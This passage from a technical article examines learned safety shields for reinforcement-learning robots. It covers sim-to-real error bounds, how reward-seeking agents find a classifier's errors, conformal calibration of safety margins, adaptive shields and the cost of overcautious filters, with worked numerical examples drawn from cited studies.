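difference in total reward ≤ [2γ/(1 − γ)²] × average total variation distance

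With γ = 0.99, the factor is 19,800 and the total reward is at most 100, so the bound is informative only if the average distance is below about 0.5%. The average also depends on the policy, so it changes as the agent learns.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) compares whole runs instead of single steps. It bounds the real failure probability by the simulated one plus a gap α. Errors that cancel out during a run do not increase α, and the bound has no factor H. In the version for costs, only errors in the dangerous direction count, so α is zero if high costs are always at least as likely in the simulator as in reality. This suits a conservative simulator, which is often deliberately far from the real distribution. The containment argument doesn't require the two to be close either. However, nobody can determine α from the simulator alone.

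### How an agent finds the classifier's errors

A low error rate does not mean that the agent rarely encounters errors, because the agent does not pick actions at random. Suppose it has 20 unsafe actions available in some state, and the classifier wrongly accepts each of them with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Suppose there are also 80 safe actions, all of which the classifier accepts. An agent that picks at random from the accepted actions would pick an unsafe one about 0.25% of the time. But unsafe actions often have a higher expected reward, because driving faster or closer to an obstacle saves time. If every unsafe action has a higher expected reward than every safe one, an agent that picks the accepted action with the highest expected reward will pick an unsafe one 18% of the time, more than 70 times as often.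 With 200 unsafe actions, it would do so 87% of the time.

A network's errors are usually not independent, because similar actions get similar scores. If all 20 actions pass or fail together, the chance that any passes is 1%. But an agent that visits 100 different states of this kind has a 63% chance of finding at least one error, assuming errors in different states are independent, and it may then return to that state. A crash would teach the agent to avoid the action, but a narrow escape earns the full reward and makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

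The same effect can corrupt the labels before any agent is involved. The safety Bellman equation assigns each state the value of its best available action, so one wrongly predicted escape is enough to make a dangerous state look safe. If none of 20 possible escapes works, and the world model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly predicting success for each, the state has an 18% chance of being labelled "safe". *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how a world model that predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions makes the safety value overconfident, so the safety filter intervenes too late.

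### Why good test results may not carry over

A shield also changes which states the agent visits. An unshielded robot that drives towards the wall crashes, and the run ends. A shielded robot keeps approaching until the shield stops it, so it may spend much of its time near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where the classifier is least reliable.

Suppose the classifier is wrong in 10% of states near the boundary and 0.1% of states elsewhere. If 2% of the test states are near the boundary, the measured error rate is about 0.3%. If the shielded agent spends 40% of its time there, its actual error rate is about 4%, even though neither the classifier nor the real system has changed. Testing on states from the shielded agent's own runs gives a more relevant error rate, but it may become outdated as soon as the agent updates its policy.

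Statistical guarantees depend on the same condition. Mootz and colleagues set their filter's threshold using a held-out set of hazards. They sort the hazards by the danger score that the classifier gives them. For n hazards and a permitted miss rate δ, the threshold is the score in position

k = δ(n + 1), rounded down

starting from the lowest. With 999 hazards and δ = 2%, this is the 20th lowest score. A new hazard then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold and passing, provided that it is exchangeable with the held-out ones. If the agent seeks out hazards with low scores, this condition no longer holds.

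The guarantee also averages over all kinds of hazard. In the earlier maze experiment, the filter based on an ordinary world model missed a much larger share of hazards caused by the block than of hazards overall. Its overall miss rate could therefore be much higher than 2% in a maze with many blocks and few walls.

In one test of their robot hand outside its training conditions, Chuang and colleagues took goals from a region 1.5 times as large as the original, so about half or more of the goals lay outside the original region. The hand reached between 28 and 42 of 50 goals without the filter, depending on the object, and between 19 and 39 with it. Both versions dropped the wineglass twice and nothing else, so the filter made the hand less capable without any visible gain in safety.

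The filter did better when the robot's arm moved quickly while the hand was turning an object, which had never happened in training. The object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without it. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### When rejecting safe actions does harm

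False-unsafe errors usually cost reward. When Chuang and colleagues had the hand spin a lightbulb with the palm facing up, the filter reduced the average from 1.24 turns per goal to 0.74. The hand never dropped the bulb in this test, with or without the filter, so the intervention brought no measurable benefit. (Their filter adjusts actions instead of rejecting them, but the cost is similar.)

An overly cautious filter can also prevent a robot from finishing its task. In the trials with the moving arm, the filter sometimes kept the lightbulb in the hand but stopped the bulb from turning. *VLPSA* reports a related problem: a robot keeps trying to pick up an object that its filter prevents it from touching.

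A robot that does almost nothing may appear safe if only its violations are counted. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which control a robot based on camera images and written instructions. In simulated household tasks, models that had not been trained on these tasks had no safety violation in 78–83% of runs, but completed less than 2% of the tasks. In half to four-fifths of their apparently safe runs, they never touched an object relevant to the task. Of all the runs in which they did touch one, 30–54% involved a violation. A designer who compares classifiers only by the number of violations could therefore choose one that stops the robot from doing anything.

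Sometimes rejecting a safe action causes the very harm the shield is meant to prevent. Suppose the robot is standing still 3 metres from the wall, and a vehicle 5 metres behind it is approaching at 6 m/s. The vehicle slows at 3 m/s², so it needs 6 metres to stop. The robot could move forward 1.5 metres in time and avoid both the vehicle and the wall. If the classifier wrongly rejects every forward movement, the shield keeps the robot still and the vehicle hits it at about 2.4 m/s.

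Even when the simulator is conservative, the classifier can reject every action although an escape exists. The classifier may fail to reproduce the "safe" label of the only escape, or the simulator may be so pessimistic that it labels even the real escape "unsafe". The agent then has to use its fallback action, and standing still is a poor fallback when the danger is approaching.

### What changes on real hardware

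*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, warns that a policy can still succeed at its task after transfer to hardware even when its safety assumptions no longer hold. For example, a robot may place objects accurately but press too hard, or its safety interventions may come too late. Task success on hardware is therefore not enough to show that a safety mechanism still works.

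The robot hand is one of the few systems with detailed results for both simulation and hardware. When motion-capture cameras tracked the object, the hand reached about as many goals as in simulation and dropped objects no more often. With a depth camera on the wrist, the result depended on the object. The table gives the success rates without the filter, then the number of drops in 300 goals on the real hand with and without it.

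| Object | Goals reached in simulation | Goals reached on the real hand | Real drops without the filter | Real drops with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | similar to the real hand | 95% | 3 | 0 |
| Rubber duck | similar to the real hand | 88% | 12 | 2 |
| Knife | 90% | 54% | 22 | 4 |
| Wineglass | 84% | 50% | 51 | 40 |

Chuang and colleagues compared the object positions estimated from the camera with motion-capture data. The estimates for the lightbulb and the duck were as accurate as in simulation. The estimates for the knife and the wineglass occasionally had large errors that did not occur in simulation, although the researchers had added several kinds of noise to the simulated images. They suggest that these errors explain the lower success rates. The errors can't fully explain the filter's weak effect on the wineglass, because the knife estimates had them too and the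 filter still prevented most drops of the knife.

Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real safety more directly, although their robots had no safety filter. They tested three trained models on two tasks, under familiar and changed conditions, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs for each of the 12 combinations. Success rates in simulation and reality had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together. The correlation was 0.88 for the share of runs that were both successful and safe, but only 0.09 for the violation rate.

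With only 12 pairs, the correlations behind this contrast are imprecise. Even if the pairs were independent, the true correlation for violations could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person judged violations on the real robot, while a program judged them in simulation. Some unsafe behaviour occurred both in simulation and on the real robot. For example, one model knocked over an object before opening a drawer. Simulation can therefore reveal dangerous behaviour to look for on the real robot, but these results give no reason to expect it to occur equally often there.

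## How can data from the real system check and correct the classifier?

Every step a real robot takes tests the simulator. Engineers can log the state s before the step, the action a and the state s′ after it, then check whether s′ lies in S(s, a), the set of outcomes the simulator allows. A single s′ outside this set shows that the simulator isn't conservative, however many earlier steps passed the check, because each pass applies only to the state and action tested.

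### Checking logged transitions

Suppose the simulator allows any braking strength from 3 to 5 m/s². During 0.1 seconds of full braking, the speed should then fall by 0.3 to 0.5 m/s. If the sensors measure this fall to within 0.05 m/s, a check can have three results:

| Measured fall in speed | Possible true fall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m/s | 0.35–0.45 m/s | Pass |
| 0.28 m/s | 0.23–0.33 m/s | Undecided |
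| 0.20 m/s | 0.15–0.25 m/s | Violation |

Checking single steps can reveal errors that cancel out over a whole run. In the earlier example of brakes that respond 0.2 seconds late, measuring stopping distances from 6 m/s would not reveal the error. In the first 0.1 seconds after the brake command, however, the real robot doesn't slow down, while the simulated robot's speed always falls by at least 0.3 m/s. The first logged braking, at any speed, would therefore show that the simulator lacks the delay.

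Passes are much weaker evidence. As with successful simulator runs, 300 independent transitions without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 1%, even if conditions stay the same. Three hundred steps from one drive on a dry floor resemble each other, so they are much weaker evidence than 300 independent transitions, and they provide no evidence about wet floors.

The safety argument requires containment to hold for the fallback and for every action the shield accepts. The fallback deserves the most testing, because the whole argument depends on it and a well-behaved agent rarely triggers it. Engineers can test full braking in an open space, where weak brakes do no harm. These tests will not reveal a wet patch beside a wall, so engineers also need to run slow, careful tests in the places where the robot will work.

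If the real brakes turn out to slow the robot at only 2 m/s², it needs 9 metres to stop from 6 m/s instead of the 6 metres in the simulator. The engineers have to widen the simulator's limits, compute new labels and retrain the classifier. Until they have done so, the robot should drive no faster than 4.9 m/s at 6 metres from the wall.

### Choosing a margin from real errors

A violation shows that something is wrong but not how large the margin needs to be. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the margin using errors on data held out of training. It makes no assumptions about how the errors are distributed or what kind of model produced them.

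Suppose engineers make 19 emergency stops with the real robot and want at most 10% of future stops to exceed the predicted distance plus the margin. They proceed as follows:

1. For each stop, subtract the predicted distance from the real one. Positive errors mean that the robot needed more room than predicted.
2. Sort the errors. In centimetres, they might be −12, −9, −8, −6, −5, −5, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 18 and 31.
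3. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where n is the number of stops and δ is the permitted miss rate. Here k = 20 × 0.9 = 18.
4. Use the error in position k as the margin. The 18th error is 18 centimetres.

If the next stop is like the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 when all 20 errors are sorted from smallest to largest. It exceeds the margin only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. For a miss rate of 5%, the engineers would have to set the margin at the largest earlier error, 31 centimetres. For 1%, they would need at least 99 stops.

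The 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 stops that the engineers might have recorded. For the margin they got from their particular set, there is about a one in twelve chance that the true miss rate is above 20%, so a small calibration set is a poor basis for a strict limit.

The method also requires the new stop to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, and a shield makes this hard to ensure. Suppose the real brakes are 5% weaker than the model predicts (3.8 instead of 4 m/s²). The robot then needs about 6 centimetres more than predicted to stop from 3 m/s, and 24 centimetres more from 6 m/s. If engineers calibrate the margin on slow drives and the shield then lets the agent drive faster, the margin will be too small at those higher speeds. Tightening a shield also changes the agent's behaviour, so each correction can make the data it was based on out of date.

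In this example, the engineers could calibrate the relative error, because the real stopping distance is 5.3% longer than predicted at every speed. That works only if they know how the error grows. Otherwise they have to collect new data after each change to the agent or the shield.

### Treating each run as one example

The steps within a run depend on each other, but whole runs with independently drawn starting states can be exchangeable as long as the policy stays the same. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use this to check a finished policy when nobody knows the system's true dynamics. They call the check conformal safety analysis:

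1. A learned model predicts the states that the policy will visit over the next K steps.
2. Conformal prediction turns the errors in 1,000 recorded runs into a margin around each predicted state.
3. For 2,000 new starting states, a verification program checks whether any state within these margins is a failure.
4. A formula converts the share of starting states that pass into a lower limit on the probability of a safe run.

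The margins must hold at all K steps at once. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the permitted miss rate equally among the steps. With a total of 10% and 50 steps, each step gets 0.2%, so its margin is the second-largest of the 1,000 errors. With more than 100 steps, 1,000 runs are too few to give a finite margin.

Ma and colleagues also tried a method that weights the error at each step and records only the largest weighted error in each run, so one ranking covers the whole run. They used 100 runs to choose the weights and the other 900 to set the margins, which depend on the 811th smallest of the 900 recorded errors. In most of their tests, the two methods gave almost the same guarantees.

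The final formula is

probability of a safe run ≥ [p − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))] × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

where p is the share of starting states that passed, N is their number, α is the total miss rate of the margins and δ covers bad luck in drawing the starting states. With N = 2,000, α = 10% and δ = 5%, the result is at most 82.9%, even if every starting state passes. The guarantee therefore still allows a failure in about one run out of six. The theorem also assumes that the margins hold with 90% probability from each individual starting state, whereas ordinary conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starting states. A group of unusually difficult starting states could do much worse.

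Ma and colleagues trained policies to pass this check in seven simulated settings, including a pole balanced on a cart, lane following and drones. For the pole, none of the competing methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second). The policy from Ma and colleagues had a high guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). Some competing drone policies also passed for long periods, but only because the drones had learned to stay almost in place.

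Like Hsu and colleagues' guarantee for new rooms, this one applies to the policy that the researchers tested. It doesn't protect an agent during learning, when training collects runs with random actions at first and the unfinished policy later, and no shield blocks unsafe actions.

### When friction or mass changes

A robot may also run on a different floor or carry a different load each time it starts. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that adjusts to such changes without retraining. In the paper's simulated tasks, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction vary from one episode to the next, and the robot has no sensor for any of them.

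Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of several fixed functions, which neural networks learned beforehand from 1,000 recorded episodes. During operation, the robot changes only the weights, fitting them to its latest transitions, so a slippery floor leads to different weights from a rough one. Fitting the weights takes little computation because the robot only solves a small system of equations.

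The shield uses these predictions whenever the robot comes near an obstacle. It samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each and calculates

score = predicted clearance − 2LΓ

The clearance is the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required minimum distance. Γ is the conformal margin for the prediction error, and L limits how quickly the clearance can change with the predicted positions. The margin counts twice because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle can both be wrong. With L = 1, a predicted clearance of 12 centimetres is enough if Γ is 5 centimetres but not if Γ is 7. The shield picks at random from the highest-scoring actions with a positive score. If no action has a positive score, it takes the one with the highest score.

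Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the data aren't exchangeable, because the states that the robot visits change as it moves. They respond in two ways. The calibration data come only from the current episode, in which the hidden properties stay the same, and the margin adapts as new errors arrive. A common rule for adapting it is

next miss rate setting = current setting + η(δ − m)

where δ is the target miss rate, η is the size of the adjustment and m is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. A lower setting gives a larger margin. With δ = 2%, one miss lowers the setting as much as 49 hits raise it, so over a long period about one prediction in 50 misses. This works without exchangeability, but it controls only the long-run frequency. The margin grows after a miss, which may be too late.

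The robot also needs data before it can set a margin, so for the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield collects errors without applying the conformal margin. The robot therefore has the least protection while it is still learning about the floor, which could be unusually slippery. Using a margin from a conservative simulator during these steps seems sensible, but Kwon and colleagues did not test this.

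They prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where ε is the share of steps at which no action has a positive score. They set δ to 2%. If the shield found no acceptable action in 5% of steps, the limit would be 6.9%. Even with ε = 0, a limit of 2% allows 20 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps. The proof also assumes that the conformal margin holds with the stated probability at each step, which the adaptive rule ensures only in the long run.

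The experiments, all in simulation, covered four tasks with two types of robot. The hidden properties ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. The final tests used values outside that range, either from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and had more obstacles. Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training method that discourages actions with high long-term cost. This combination consistently came close to the best balance of reward and safety, even though the six competing methods received the true values of the hidden properties. The robot was close enough to an obstacle to activate the shield in 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task, and computing time per episode rose by 5% to 45%.

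### Starting cautiously and loosening later

Real data can also show that the simulator is more pessimistic than necessary. An early approach by Shih and co-authors starts with a cautious safe set and enlarges it as the robot's dynamics become known. For the braking robot, this would mean starting with an assumed braking strength of 3 m/s² and raising it once there is enough evidence of stronger brakes.

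Each update is another chance to make a mistake. If engineers recalculate the limit 20 times with 95% confidence each time, and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one limit is wrong. The confidence level therefore has to cover the whole series of updates. It also makes sense to tighten the limits after a single violation but loosen them only after many passes, because a limit that is too loose does more harm than one that is too tight.

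Wendl and colleagues build this loosening into the learning algorithm, which they call SOOPER. Before learning starts, they describe the real system as any model whose predictions differ from the simulator's by at most u(s, a). This has the same form as the containment condition, so engineers can check it with logged transitions. A cautious policy from the simulator serves as the fallback. At each step, the agent may carry out its own action only if

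cost so far + pessimistic future cost < budget

where the future cost assumes that the fallback takes over after this action, and costs further in the future count for less. The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. Suppose the budget is 5, the agent has already incurred a cost of 2 and the expected future cost after some action is 2.5. If uncertainty adds 1, the total is 5.5 and the fallback takes over. If more data reduce this addition to 0.2, the total is 4.7 and the agent may take the action. The safe region grows in this way without anyone redrawing its boundary.

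The agent practices mostly inside the learned model. A practice run ends when the fallback would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid the fallback whenever it can earn more by itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, because data from those states can enlarge the safe region.

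The proof that the agent stays within its budget in every episode makes several assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution, and the dynamics and costs change gradually, with known limits.
- The true system always stays within the uncertainty that the learned model reports.
- The fallback is safe for every model that the designers consider possible.
- From every state, the fallback costs no more than the best policy that keeps within the budget.

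Under the same assumptions, the average gap between the agent's reward and the best policy's tends to zero. The practical version estimates uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagree, and this estimate is not guaranteed to include the true system. As with SPiDR, a budget above zero permits some harm.

The tests support the method despite these gaps. In five simulated tasks with deliberately wrong dynamics, SOOPER was the only method tested that stayed within the budget throughout learning in every task. It also did so on the real race car described earlier.

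### Deciding when to recover

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a simple backup controller in place of a simulator-trained policy, and requires a region in which this controller is known to keep the system forever. The agent may leave the region as long as the backup controller can bring it back.

A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a standard deviation with each prediction, models how the system moves. The standard deviation is usually larger where there are fewer data. Before the agent acts, the shield predicts the result of its action and of up to N further steps under the backup controller. It allows the action only if, with a wide allowance for error, the system would avoid failure states throughout and end up back inside the region.

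In most of the tests, the permitted risk per step was one in 100,000, which requires an allowance of about 4.3 standard deviations. Suppose the shield predicts that the braking robot will stop 1 metre from the wall. If the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the allowance is 43 centimetres, which leaves a margin of 57 centimetres. If the standard deviation is 30 centimetres, the allowance is 129 centimetres, which is more than the predicted distance to the wall, so the backup controller takes over. As the data accumulate, the standard deviation shrinks and the shield permits more actions.

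Calculating the allowance from a formula takes much less computation than simulation. To show by simulation, with 99% confidence, that the risk is below one in 100,000, the shield would need about 460,000 runs without a failure for every action. However, an allowance of 4.3 standard deviations gives the stated risk for only one boundary. With four state variables, a region of this size around the prediction contains the true state with a probability of about 99.9%, which is below the 99.999% that the stated risk requires.

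The overall guarantee adds up the risk permitted at each step. It assumes that the dynamics are smooth, the disturbances have known limits, the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are correct, and the true distribution of outcomes is close to Gaussian. The last assumption is doubtful when a robot might touch an obstacle, because the outcomes then fall into two separate groups.

In ten simulated environments with five runs each, the shielded agents had no violations at the end of training. In some of them, PPO-Lag, a common method that only penalises violations, violated the limits in every run. But Goodall reports that the shielded agents had temporary violations early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data to estimate its own uncertainty. A conservative simulator is most useful at this stage, when a shield that learns its model from scratch is weakest.

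In the hardest environment, a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at all 1,000 steps. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright and had no violations, but its learned policy never controlled it. Goodall attributes this to the quality of the backup controller and the small region where that controller is known to work. More data about the robot would not by itself enlarge that region.

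### Why rejected actions tend to stay rejected

The hopping robot illustrates a general problem with learning behind a shield. If the classifier wrongly accepts an action (a false-safe error), the agent can try it, and a crash or narrow escape will provide data to correct the label. But the agent never tries an action that the classifier wrongly rejects (a false-unsafe error), so no data contradict the label and the error can last forever. A classifier that learns only from the outcomes of the agent's actions will therefore tend to become more cautious over time, even if most of its remaining errors are false-unsafe.

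With a simulator, measuring one property of the robot can correct many labels. Suppose the robot brakes hard 200 times in open space, and its braking strength is always between 3.9 and 4.1 m/s². The engineers might raise the lower limit in the simulator from 3 to 3.8 m/s², which reduces the distance required to stop from 6 m/s from 6 metres to about 4.7. They can then label more states as safe, including states the robot has never visited, without having driven it near a wall.

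This works if the same property determines safety in both places. If the floor beside the wall is wet, a simulator adjusted using tests in open space will overestimate how well the robot brakes there. The robot can reduce this risk by gradually increasing the speed at which it approaches the wall. It could start at 2 m/s, check how well it brakes, and go faster only if the results stay within the limits. At 2 m/s, it needs only 67 centimetres to stop even if it brakes at 3 m/s², so it can gather data much closer to the wall without relying on the new limit.

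Engineers cannot correct every wrong label with a safe test. If an action is harmless but, as far as they know, could be fatal, the only direct test is to try it. They then have to decide whether the possible reward justifies the risk, and it may well not if they have only one robot and it is expensive.

### Learning the shield without a simulator

The alternative is to learn the shield entirely from the real system. ADVICE, a method by Bethell and colleagues, trains an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) to distinguish the features of observed safe and unsafe behaviour, and adjusts the safety threshold during later learning. It needs no model of the system but needs unsafe examples, so some harm has to happen first.

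A shield may also learn from such examples too slowly to prevent much harm during training, as happened with the latent shield in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes more knowledge at the start. Its shield is given the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. As the agent explores, the method estimates these probabilities by counting outcomes, then recalculates the shield. A conservative simulator could supply the initial list of outcomes, so the method complements the worst-case approach well when designers want to allow a small risk.

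The shield's behaviour depends on how it treats uncertainty. Suppose a drone can take a shortcut between two buildings or a detour with no risk. A gust in the shortcut would cause a crash. A pilot has flown the shortcut 20 times without one, and the permitted risk is 5%. Brorholt and colleagues compare three kinds of estimate, which in this example give:

| Estimate used by the shield | Estimated risk | Shortcut |
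|---|---|---|
| Upper end of a 95% confidence interval | 30% | Blocked |
| Single best estimate | 4.5% | Allowed |
| Lower end of the same interval | about 0% | Allowed |

The interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the true probability within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the observed frequency, where n is the number of flights and δ is 5%. The single estimate of 1/22 comes from adding two imaginary flights to the data, one with a crash and one without.

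A shield that uses the upper end is robust, meaning it assumes the worst case consistent with the data. To accept the shortcut, it would need 738 flights without a crash, or about 2,100 if the confidence has to cover 1,000 uncertain probabilities at once. But the shield blocks the shortcut, so the agent never makes these flights and the estimate stays at 30%. Brorholt and colleagues warn that an overly conservative shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to improve the shield.

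A shield that uses the lower end is optimistic. It avoids this trap by letting the agent try the shortcut until the lower end rises above 5%. If the real risk is 30%, this takes about 30 flights, in which the agent can expect to crash nine times. Those crashes do no damage in a simulator, but with real drones the pilot's 20 flights and the detour would be the better choice.
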